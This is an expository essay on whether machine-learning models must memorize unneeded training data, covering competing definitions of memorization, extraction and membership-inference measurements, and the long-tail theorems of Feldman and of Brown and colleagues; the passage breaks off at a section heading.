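# Is memorization of unneeded training data an unavoidable cost of capable models?

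## What it means for a model to memorize something it does not need

A model memorizes when it stores particulars from its training examples, as opposed to patterns that many examples share. A language model trained on millions of web pages learns spelling, grammar and the capitals of countries. Some models can also reproduce a private person's telephone number or a page of a novel, though neither seems likely to help them predict other text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, using GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages linked from Reddit. They generated a large amount of text, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorized and, with OpenAI's help, traced 604 of them to the training data. One contained a named individual's postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Whether a capable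 model could avoid memorizing such material depends partly on what "memorize" means, and researchers use the word in several incompatible ways.

### How training works, and why it seemed to favor patterns

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs the function on examples, scores the errors with a loss function and nudges the parameters so that the total loss falls. For an image classifier, an example is a picture with a label such as "bird". A language model needs no separate labels, because the text supplies its own answers. Software cuts each document into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every position the model gives a probability to each token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next gives the probability of the document:

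$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this product, so training raises the probability the model assigns to the training documents. A model that put probability 1 on every correct next token would have a loss of zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to the training task is therefore to memorize what follows every passage in the training set.

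Developers want models that predict well on text they have never seen. The traditional account of how to achieve this leaves little room for memorization. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) summarizes that account: a learning algorithm uses regularization to balance fit to the training data against model complexity. Fitting one mislabeled or very unusual example adds complexity but gains only one correct answer, so a well-tuned algorithm should learn the general patterns without fitting that example.

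Language models seemed especially unlikely to memorize individual documents because they train on huge collections of text and go through them only a few times. GPT-2 made about twelve passes over 40 gigabytes, and its loss on the training text ended up only about 10 percent below its loss on new text. This gap is an average over all 40 gigabytes, so a few hundred stored passages would barely affect it, but many people took its small size as a sign that the model had not stored individual documents.

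The traditional account already had problems in image classification. Feldman notes that neural networks often fit 95 to 100 percent of their training labels while scoring 50 to 80 percent on new images. The same algorithms can fit more than 90 percent of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, even when every label has been replaced with a random one. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must have stored the pairs. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, go further and doubt that anyone can say where a general pattern ends and a stored sample begins. That seems right about the inside of a network, but researchers can measure memorization without drawing that line, using definitions that compare the model with a baseline.

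### Label memorization

Feldman's definition takes as its baseline the same training run without the example in question. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the dataset, and $(x_i, y_i)$ one example with its label. Then

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is the model that comes out of training and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset with example $i$ removed. The probabilities reflect the chance elements in training, such as the random starting values of the parameters. Suppose a dataset holds a single photograph of some rare bird. If training with the photograph yields the right label 95 percent of the time and training without it 10 percent of the time, the score is 0.85. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5. The score belongs to the dataset as much as to the photograph: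 add a second, similar picture of the same species and it may drop to almost nothing. Averaged over examples and over possible datasets, it equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, which is why a large gap proves that a good deal of label memorization has taken place.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to text by replacing the label with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. Retraining once per document was impractical, so they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not. The difference in accuracy was 0.65 for an old press release in capital letters and 0.04 for a notice about stock options, one of many built from the same template. These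 models went through their data sixty times, far more than is usual, so the experiment is better evidence about which texts models memorize than about how much an ordinary model memorizes. Even this shortcut takes too much compute for large models, and *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) links that limitation to the many substitute definitions now in use, of which word-for-word reproduction is the most popular.

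### Excess memorization, in bits

A photograph of a bird contains much more than its label, including the twig, the light and a blurred fence. To measure how much of this ends up in a model, we need a unit of information. Entropy, written $H$, is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to identify an unknown outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. A random decimal digit has $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, so a ten-digit telephone number with random digits has about 33.

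Mutual information is the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: $I(X;M)=H(X)-H(X\mid M)$. Someone who sees the first six digits of the telephone number gains 20 bits of information about it and still lacks 13.

A useful model must share some information with its training data, or it would have learned nothing. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, therefore subtract what the model has learned about the world in general. They imagine an observer who knows the full data distribution $P$, meaning every regularity in the source of the data, but does not know which examples the learner happened to receive. The quantity of interest is how much the model $M$ would tell this observer about the sample $X$:

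$$I(X;M\mid P)=H(X\mid P)-H(X\mid M,P)$$

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) uses the term "excess memorization" for a model's memorization of training data it does not need. The paper shows that this equals the model's total information about the training sample minus its information about the data distribution.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a learner sees 100 tosses of a coin whose bias it doesn't know and has to predict later tosses. The coin is in fact fair. A model that keeps the whole list of tosses holds 100 bits of excess information, because even an observer who knows the coin is fair could not have guessed the list. A model that keeps only the number of heads predicts just as well and holds about 4.4 bits. A learner who knew the bias beforehand could ignore the tosses and hold none. Some excess is therefore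 normal even in a sensible learner. The more serious concern is an excess comparable to the size of the data, which Brown and colleagues prove is unavoidable for certain tasks.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, because it averages over datasets that were never drawn and requires knowledge of $P$. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) approximates it for a single model and a single text using compression. If a model gives a text probability $p$, a standard coding method can compress the text to about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The paper compares the code length under the trained model with the code length under a reference model, usually a larger one trained on more data, which stands in for $P$. If the reference model gives every ten-digit telephone number the same probability, a particular number takes about 33 bits to encode.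 If the trained model gives that number a probability of one half, it takes 1 bit, and the other 32 must be stored in the trained model. The paper contrasts this with the answer to "What is $2^{100}$?", a string of 31 digits. A reference model that can do arithmetic encodes those digits in few bits, so a correct answer counts as generalization, however often the question appeared in training. The method's weak point is the reference model, since anything it fails to learn about the world looks like memorization in the model under test.

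### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means getting a model to output a training sequence that it could not have produced without training on it. Carlini and colleagues called a string extractable if there is some prompt after which it is the model's most likely continuation. They noted that a prompt could make any string extractable by including it after "Repeat the following sentence", and avoided the problem by using short prompts. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. GPT-2 produced 25 correct digits of pi when given "3.14159" and 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several variants of the definition, which differ in where the prompt comes from, how exact the match must be and how many attempts are allowed.

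Predictable text is a harder problem than trick prompts. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Morris and colleagues report that models correctly completed calendars, alphabets and a list of American presidents even though those passages had been filtered out of their training data. They conclude that output alone does not prove memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that such filtering leaves near-duplicates behind, and that a control group is needed regardless. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and of 5,000 similar passages written later. The model correctly continued 7.54 percent of the old passages for ten tokens, but judging by the control group, it would have gotten 1.84 percent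 right without training on them, about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With fifty tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, so only long matches are good evidence of memorization.

The same comparison shows that a model can memorize text that no one could practically get out of it. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as a control, which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could not have been trained on. Passages covering 68.5 percent of the older novel had a higher probability than anything in the control, where the highest probability for a fifty-token passage was at most $10^{-21}$. A passage at that threshold averages about 38 percent per token, which is remarkably high for literary prose, but generating it in full would take some $3\times10^{21}$ attempts. Only 12.3 percent of the book could be generated word for word within 100,000 attempts.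 Cooper and colleagues now reserve "extractable" for text that passes both tests.

Membership inference has a more modest goal, which is to decide whether a text the attacker already has was in the training data. The simplest method calls a text a member if the model's loss on it falls below a chosen cutoff. Stronger methods train additional models with and without the text to learn what loss to expect in each case. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters for this purpose. They measured success by the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. Under typical training conditions, it stayed below 0.7.

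A successful extraction shows that a text was in the training data, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains, but not every text in the training data can be extracted. On some small models, Morris and colleagues found that membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, scored 0.97 out of 1 while extraction recovered nothing. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well the two attacks worked on individual examples. *TRAP* (2026) describes the various measures as one family, all of which compare a text's probability under the model with some reference. The measures can disagree because a text can stand out against one reference and not another.

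### Six hard cases

Suppose a model completes each of the texts below correctly. The table shows what follows under each notion.

| Text | Label memorization | Excess memorization | Extraction | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | About zero | None | No; any competent model would produce it | Says nothing about a particular page |
| A famous poem | About zero for any one copy | Little or none | Yes | Shows the poem was there, but not which copy |
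| An obscure person's birthday, from one obituary | High | 8.5 bits or none, depending on $P$ | Too short to prove by itself | Weak evidence |
| A phone number seen once | High | About 33 bits | Yes, if it comes out within a realistic number of attempts | Strong evidence |
| A typo in one article | High at that word | A few bits | Too short to prove by itself | Weak evidence |
| A random 128-bit hash seen once | High | 128 bits | Yes, if it comes out within a realistic number of attempts | Nearly conclusive |

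The measures conflict most over the poem. A model may recite it perfectly, yet removing any one copy from the training data changes nothing, because hundreds of others remain. Zhang and colleagues found that their score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39 across about 38,000 news articles that had near-duplicates in the dataset. Measures based on the model's output instead rise strongly with repetition. Which measure matters depends on who is using it. A publisher, for example, will care that the model can reproduce the poem, even if the poem's score is zero.

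Under the formal definition, whether a memorized birthday counts as excess depends on the choice of $P$. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as its standard example of an arbitrary fact. Einstein's appears on many pages, while another person's may appear only once, in an obituary, and a model can't work out either from a rule. A date has about 8.5 bits of entropy. If $P$ describes all text about the world, including other pages that mention this person, then the imagined observer already knows the date and the model has learned something true. If $P$ describes only how obituaries are written, with dates falling at random, all 8.5 bits are excess. Both choices of $P$ are reasonable, and label memorization is high under either.

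A one-off typo is like a mislabeled photograph. The observer knows how often typists make mistakes, but not that this typist made one here. A misspelling that thousands of people make is different, because learning it makes a model better at reading and correcting what people write.

With the hash, the only open question is whether the model really saw it just once. Any success above chance must come from the training data, so researchers plant random strings, known as canaries, to measure memorization. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted invented biographies with birthdays and random identifiers into its training data, from zero to 256 times each. In naturally occurring data, the count is easy to get wrong. Carlini and colleagues recovered an 87-character random string that appeared in only one of GPT-2's training documents, but ten times within it.

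Feldman and colleagues object that definitions based on extraction do not distinguish relevant material, such as the capitals of countries, from irrelevant material. Their own approach does, once someone has specified the distribution. On this view, an unneeded detail is information in a training example that a learner who knew the true distribution would not use for prediction. Which details are unneeded therefore depends on what the model will have to predict. Every detail, including the hash, is useful for reducing training loss, but the hash helps predict new web pages only if it appears again. A model that writes computer code does not need the telephone number, while one that answers directory inquiries does. Developers of general-purpose chatbots do not know in advance what users will ask, and some of the questions will be about obscure people.

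### Four readings of "unavoidable"

On the strictest reading, no training procedure could come close to the best accuracy achievable with a given amount of data without memorizing. Only a mathematical proof could establish this, and the proof would be only as good as its assumptions about the data. Feldman's theorem and the lower bound of Brown and colleagues are results of this type.

A weaker claim is that today's networks memorize because of how people train them. Some other procedure might reach the same accuracy without memorization. Feldman asks whether memorization is necessary or "merely an artifact of the current learning methods".

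Developers can limit memorization with methods such as differential privacy, which restricts how far any one example can change the result of training. For a company about to release a model, memorization is "unavoidable" if the company can't accept the resulting loss of ability, or the extra data and computing needed to make up for it. What is acceptable depends partly on what the model is for, so a hospital may judge differently from a search company.

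The person whose telephone number was on the web page cares instead about whether anyone can extract it from the model. Brown and colleagues state that their bound on stored information does not show that an attacker with realistic computing power could recover the data. The answer can differ across the four readings. For example, a model might have to store a detail that no one will ever retrieve. It might also be very hard to keep a detail out of a model even when no theorem requires the model to store it.

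## Why rare examples must be fitted

Feldman proved a version of the strictest reading of "unavoidable" for the memorization of labels. A classifier fits a training example if, after training, it gives that example the label it had in the training data. If enough of the data consists of rare cases, a classifier that doesn't fit the unusual examples in its training set will make more mistakes on new data than necessary, even though many of those examples are worthless.

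### Assumptions about the data

Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples. The class "bird" contains many species, photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky, and each combination can form its own group. A group need not match a category that a person would name, but all its members have the same label.

A few groups of examples are common and many are rare, but the rare groups together make up a substantial share of the data, a pattern called a long tail. Feldman cites counts from SUN, a collection of labeled scenes, where the number of examples per type of object follows this pattern. The frequencies of the different ways a bus or a person can be partly hidden follow it too. A standard model of such data is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third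 as frequent, and so on.

The argument also assumes that a learner cannot guess the label of a rare group from the other groups. A learner that has seen thousands of labeled birds and mammals but no bat might well call a bat a bird, and one labeled photograph would correct it. Labels can be unpredictable because the rule behind them is complicated, or because the rule is simple but the learner lacks the computing power to find it.

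Finally, the frequency of each group is unknown in advance, and a single example reveals little about it. Suppose a training set of $n$ examples contains exactly one example from some group, called a singleton. The group's frequency may be around $1/n$, in which case more of its members will keep appearing in new data, or the example may be an outlier from a group so rare that no other member will ever appear. Fitting the outlier doesn't improve accuracy, but ignoring a group with frequency $1/n$ reduces accuracy by up to $1/n$, and a long tail contains many such groups. A near-optimal learner, one whose expected error is close to the best achievable with the same amount of data, therefore has to fit both kinds of singleton.

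One of Feldman's examples uses only two frequencies and a training set of $n = 10,000$ examples. Half of the data comes from 5,000 groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half from 50 million groups, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. The training set will contain about 6,800 singletons, about 1,800 from the more common groups and 5,000 from the very rare ones. A learner that could identify the 5,000 could ignore them and lose less than a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, each singleton has a 27 percent chance of being worth learning. With two possible labels, ignoring all the singletons and guessing raises the learner's error by about 9 percentage points.

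### What an unfitted example costs

The formal model has $N$ groups. It draws a frequency for each group at random from a fixed list, rescales the frequencies so that they add up to 1, and assigns labels by a separate random process. Let $\overline{\mathrm{err}}(A)$ be the error of learner $A$ on new data, averaged over all the problems that this process can generate, and let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest average error that any learner could achieve. Let $\mathrm{errn}_S(A,1)$ be the expected number of singletons in the training set $S$ that $A$ leaves unfitted. Then

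$$\overline{\mathrm{err}}(A)\;\ge\;\mathrm{opt}+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{errn}_S(A,1)\big],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. The fraction looks complicated, but $\tau_1$ is just the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once in $n$ examples. A group of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. Averaging $\alpha$ with these probabilities as weights gives the fraction, because the factor $n$ cancels. The proof uses the fact that labels in this model carry no information about frequencies. A learner that mislabels a singleton's group will be wrong on whatever share of new data comes from that group, and the expected size of that share is $\tau_1$.

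Feldman works out the numbers for a Zipf distribution with 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples. The rarest group has a frequency of $0.09/n$, but $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, because a group seen once is probably not among the very rarest. About 17 percent of the training examples, or 8,500, are singletons. A learner that got all of them wrong would lose $8{,}500\times 0.47/50{,}000$, or 8 percentage points. If it guessed among ten equally common classes, it would be right a tenth of the time, so the loss would be about 7 points. This adds to the error of about 15 percent that even the best learner makes because some groups never appear in training.

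The loss from ignoring singletons depends on groups with frequencies near $1/n$. Feldman proves that if the data has no such groups, ignoring the singletons adds almost no error, however many there are.

A learner can fit an example without memorizing its label if it could have predicted the label without seeing it. If there are ten classes and nothing else indicates the right one, a learner that has not seen the label is wrong 90 percent of the time, so fitting the example reliably requires a memorization score of about 0.9.

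The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. A learner has no other members of a singleton's group to check its label against, so it should fit the label as long as that label is more likely to be correct than any other. Suppose a random process replaces one label in five with a random one. Leaving a singleton unfitted then still adds at least 80 percent as much expected error as it would with clean labels. But if one sparrow is mislabeled among hundreds of correctly labeled sparrows, the learner can detect the mistake from the others, and fitting it can do harm.

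Real photographs hardly ever recur exactly, so labeling a training photograph correctly is not useful in itself. One could alter a model to mislabel every photograph it trained on without measurably affecting its predictions on new ones. To apply the theorem to such data, Feldman has to assume that a model's prediction on one member of a group tends to agree with its predictions on the rest. If the agreement is weak, the bound shrinks. Feldman proves that this assumption holds under certain conditions for two simpler kinds of classifier, linear ones and those that copy the label of the most similar training example. For deep networks it is only a plausible conjecture, based on their resemblance to both.

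### Tests on image classifiers

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested whether real networks behave this way in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They estimated memorization scores by training each network on a random subset of the data (70 percent here), a shortcut that Zhang and colleagues later applied to text. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and 2,000 on ImageNet. They also used the same networks to measure the influence of a training image on a test image, which is how much more often a network gets the test image right if it trained on that training image.

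On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. The highest-scoring images were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled pictures. When Feldman and Zhang removed the 32 percent and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The difference is small, but it is striking that removing the memorized images hurt accuracy more, given how many of them were ambiguous or mislabeled.

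A more specific prediction is that many memorized training images should each help the model classify one or two similar test images and have little other effect. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images involved | Share of test set | Test images that depend on a single training image |
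|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Those 888 had been chosen for their sensitivity to such removals, so a large drop was expected. But accuracy on the other 9,000 or so test images barely changed, which suggests that the removed images were useful almost entirely for recognizing test images that closely resemble them.

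Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are artifacts of how people collected the data. CIFAR-100 has many such pairs, and they make memorization look more useful than it would be on truly new images. Still, more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of these pairs showed similar-looking things from different sources. The low count for MNIST also fits the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

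### Language tasks and new combinations

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. They used DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text. They estimated memorization from a single trained model by calculating how its confidence in an example's label would change if that example counted slightly less in training. In all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For film reviews, removing the top 30 percent lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for random removal. The test set had 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 13 sentences.

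The memorized examples tended to be unusual. In the most memorized tenth of negative reviews, 36 percent of the phrases were positive, compared with 23 percent across all negative reviews. One typical review praised a film's "tremendous promise" before explaining how the film wasted it. In the sentence task, one heavily memorized example required the model to know that an iPod is an MP3 player, but the two terms appeared together only once in the training data.

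So far, memorizing an example has helped with later examples that resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that it can also help with examples that resemble nothing in the training set. Their theorem is about a linear model, where the correct answer is the sum of the contributions of an example's features. Suppose a training example contains several common features and one rare one. The learner can work out the common features' contributions from other examples, subtract them, and attribute the remainder to the rare feature. Apart from any noise in the answer, one example is then enough to learn the rare feature's contribution, and the learner can handle that feature in combinations it has never seen. The proof requires most examples to contain at most one rare feature, because with more than one the learner could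 not tell which was responsible for the remainder.

They tried the same idea on small neural networks. Each input was a set of three images, mostly handwritten digits, and the task was to predict the sum of their values. Ten unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9, appeared exactly once in training. The test inputs paired two of these characters. Networks that fitted their training data closely had a test loss between 0.14 and 0.18. Networks trained with a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept them from fitting as closely, had a loss between 0.64 and 2.87. These networks all processed the three images separately before combining the results. A network that mixed the images from the first layer on had a loss of about 23 with or without the penalty, so memorization is of little use to a model that can't recombine what it has stored.

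The penalty restricts a network in other ways besides limiting memorization, so the comparison is only suggestive. The tests also reused the same ten character images, so the networks did not have to recognize a rare character in new handwriting. If the effect holds more widely, though, it changes Feldman's calculation. A memorized example may help more than its group's frequency implies, because its parts are useful elsewhere, and a group that only combines known parts in an unusual way may not need an example of its own.

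### Disputed assumptions

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to prevent a network from memorizing images while keeping them in the training set, which is different from removing them. They gave every training image a random tag and attached a small component to the network to predict the tag from the network's internal features. The component could succeed only if those features still identified individual images. On ImageNet, it got about 70 percent of the tags right. Becker and colleagues then penalized the network whenever the component succeeded.

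The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet training set by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5 percent, but this is weak evidence against Feldman. The penalty did not help on smaller portions of ImageNet, and it lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, networks trained with the penalty could no longer predict the rare classes correctly. In the full ImageNet result, the penalty applied only to the last of twelve layers, and features in layers two to six became better at identifying individual images. When Becker and colleagues penalized all twelve layers, memorization fell throughout and the gain disappeared. Feldman's theorem is also about learners close to the optimum, and a network at 68.5 percent is well short of the best results on ImageNet.

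An earlier experiment, by Arpit and colleagues in 2017, also seemed to show that networks did not need to memorize. Regularization made their networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly affected accuracy on real ones. Feldman replied that almost all of these networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly while scoring at most 78 percent on new data, so they were still memorizing a lot. Only two of the regularization techniques kept training accuracy down to about 97 percent. With those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

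The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* counts the image and language experiments as support for the theory but notes that the theorem assumes a particular kind of data. Its assumption that groups never overlap is unrealistic, but Feldman shows that a small overlap makes little difference. A large overlap complicates the mathematics, but seeing one member of a group should still raise the learner's estimate of how common the group is, which is what the result depends on.

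The assumption most likely to fail is that the labels of rare groups are unpredictable. A model with better features (internal descriptions of its inputs) might infer the label. For example, someone who knows that mammals have fur and nurse their young can classify a bat as a mammal without having seen a labeled one. The theorem allows for this, since a learner need not memorize a label it can predict, and knowledge from other sources can make many labels predictable.

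Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features and retrained only the last layer on random 70 percent subsets. Only 38 training images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, and test accuracy was 75.8 percent instead of 72.3. They conclude that most of the memorization was already in the features, which came from a network trained on every image, including those withheld from the last layer. Zheng and Jiang's experiment is a fairer test of whether better features reduce the need to memorize, because DistilBERT had acquired most of its features from other text. Memorized examples still mattered in that experiment, but not by much.

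Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) that memorization can also stop a model from learning the feature that would have made a rare label predictable. Their example is a classifier trained to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The network learns the background first because it is easier. If it could not tell individual pictures apart, it would have to use features of the animal to classify the few cows on sand. But it can memorize those few, which brings the training loss to zero and removes any pressure to learn more. On a standard test of this kind, which uses water birds and land birds, the researchers changed the training procedure to counteract the effect. Memorization scores fell, and accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 72.6 to 88.1 percent.

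Bayat and colleagues' examples don't refute the theorem, which assumes that new data comes from the same source as the training data. In the cow and camel problem, the link between animal and background disappears at test time. The theorem is also about average error, and average accuracy on the bird test fell from 97.3 to 90.4 percent. Bayat and colleagues accept that memorization is sometimes essential. Their work does show that a high memorization score doesn't prove the label was unpredictable, since a network may memorize an example whose label it could have learned to predict without doing so.

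A learner might also tell from an example's content whether its group is worth learning. In Feldman's model the content gives no information about frequency, which is why Usynin and colleagues can call mislabeled samples and useful rare ones statistically indistinguishable during training. In reality, a picture too blurred for anyone to make out the subject is probably an outlier, and any such clue reduces how much useless memorization accuracy requires. But current networks do not seem to separate useless examples from useful rare ones. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), another survey, describes an experiment in which researchers removed the neurons associated with memorization from networks trained on partly mislabeled data. The networks could no longer reproduce the wrong labels, but they also became less accurate in general.

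### Labels and whole examples

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem requires a model to store very little about each example. A label from ten equally likely classes contains 3.3 bits. In the Zipf example, the labels of all 8,500 singletons take up about 28,000 bits, less than four kilobytes. The model also needs a way to recognize other members of each group, but it doesn't have to store details such as the twig, the light or the blurred fence behind the bird.

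Language models predict tokens instead of class labels, so the theorem does not cover them directly. A birthday that appears in a single obituary is much like a singleton's label, so the same reasoning gives a model a reason to store the date, but not the wording of the obituary. Showing that a model must store whole examples takes a separate argument, which Brown and colleagues built on Feldman's model of rare groups.

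## Why irrelevant details must be stored with them

A label takes up a few bits, while the example it belongs to may take up thousands. Brown and colleagues kept Feldman's assumption that many groups appear only once in the training set, but made each group harder to learn. In their tasks, an example mixes information about its group with random detail, and a learner that has seen only one example from a group can't tell which is which. They proved that on such tasks every near-optimal learner stores a large part of its training data, much of it useless for prediction.

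### The theorem

A learning task, in this setting, is a family of related problems. Chance picks one problem from the family, which fixes the data distribution $P$. The learner receives a sample $X$ of $n$ examples from $P$, each $d$ bits long, and produces a model $M$. It has a description of the family but not of the particular problem. For certain families, Brown and colleagues showed that if a learner's average error is within a small constant of the best achievable with $n$ examples, then

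$$I(X;M\mid P)=\Omega(nd)$$

The expression $\Omega(nd)$ means "at least a fixed fraction of $nd$", where the fraction does not shrink as the examples become longer or more numerous. The whole sample contains about $nd$ bits, so the model must store at least that fraction of them. Because the formula conditions on $P$, all the bits it counts are excess memorization.

The result applies to every learning algorithm, and it also limits compression. A model can't contain more information than its own length, so on these tasks a near-optimal model must be as large as its training set, up to a constant factor. *What must machine learning models memorize?*, Brown's plain-language account of the work, compares the stored details to *Harry Potter*, a passage of which GPT-3 had memorized, since many people speak English without having read the book. The comparison explains why the details are useless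 but not why a learner has to keep them. Someone who learned English from thousands of books can forget any one of them, but the theorem concerns subjects on which the learner has only one book.

The argument depends on the learner not knowing $P$. A learner that knew $P$ could ignore the sample, output the best predictor and store no excess information.

### Predicting the next bit

One of the two tasks is a simplified version of language modeling. Each group has its own reference string of $d$ random bits. A training example consists of the group's number, its reference string up to a random point, and the next bit as the label. Random errors flip some of the bits. Suppose group 7's reference string begins 10110010. A training example might contain the first five bits with the third one wrong, 10010, followed by the label 0. Later the model receives another piece from group 7, perhaps 101,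 and must predict the next bit.

The proof turns this into a game between Alice and Bob. Alice has one training example from a group and sends Bob a message. Bob then receives a new piece of the same reference string, with its own random length, and must predict the next bit. Alice represents the learning algorithm, her message represents the model, and Bob represents whoever uses the model later.

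Leave out the random errors for now, and let $d$ be 1,000. Alice's string, including the label, has about 500 bits on average. If she knew the length of Bob's piece, she could send him the one bit he needs. She doesn't know it, and he is equally likely to need any bit in her string. Half of the time he needs a bit beyond the end of her string and can only guess, so even a perfect message leaves him with an error of about 25 percent. If his error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that optimum, the message must satisfy

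$$I(X;M)\ \ge\ \frac{d+1}{2}\,\bigl(1-h(2\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

where $h(p)$ is the binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$.

The formula relies on the fact that the uncertainty about a string is the sum of the uncertainties about its bits, each given the bits before it. Bob must guess each bit from the message and the earlier bits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, he is wrong 26 percent of the time instead of 25. The additional errors all occur in the half of cases where Alice's string contains the answer, so he is wrong in 2 percent of those cases. His remaining uncertainty per bit is then at most $h(0.02)$, or 0.14 bits. That is about 70 bits over the whole string, so the message must contain the other 430.

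| Error above the optimum | Bob's total error | Bits the message must hold, out of about 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 25.1% | 490 |
| 1 point | 26% | 430 |
| 5 points | 30% | 266 |
| 10 points | 35% | 139 |
| 25 points | 50% (guessing) | 0 |

The bound falls quickly as Bob's error rises. If Bob could give up five points of accuracy, the bound would allow Alice to drop almost half of her string.

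The limit in the game also applies to training. If a learner could be accurate on full datasets while storing little about the groups it had seen once, Alice could use it to get around that limit. She would take her own example, invent the rest of the dataset from other groups, run the learner on the full dataset and send Bob the resulting model. Bob would then do well with a message that holds less information than the formula requires. This is impossible, so no such learner can exist. The same reasoning works when Alice has one example from each of many groups, and the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of groups.

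However, none of these 430 bits is excess memorization. Without random errors, Alice's string exactly matches part of the reference string, which an observer who knows $P$ already has. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information a model holds about its data into reusable rules, atomic facts that no rule predicts, and excess memorization of which examples happened to be in the sample. The reference string resembles an atomic fact. It is arbitrary, but it is a feature of the world and helps with prediction.

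The excess comes from the random errors. If they flip one bit in twenty, then given the reference string, the pattern of errors in a 500-bit example contains about 143 bits of information. The flipped bits mislead Bob, but Alice can't tell which ones to correct, so she has to send the string as she received it. In a dataset with 500 groups, a learner that comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the best error on these groups must store about 120 of the 143 bits. As the learner's error approaches the optimum, its model must contain nearly all the information in the singletons, including the errors.

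### Labeling clusters

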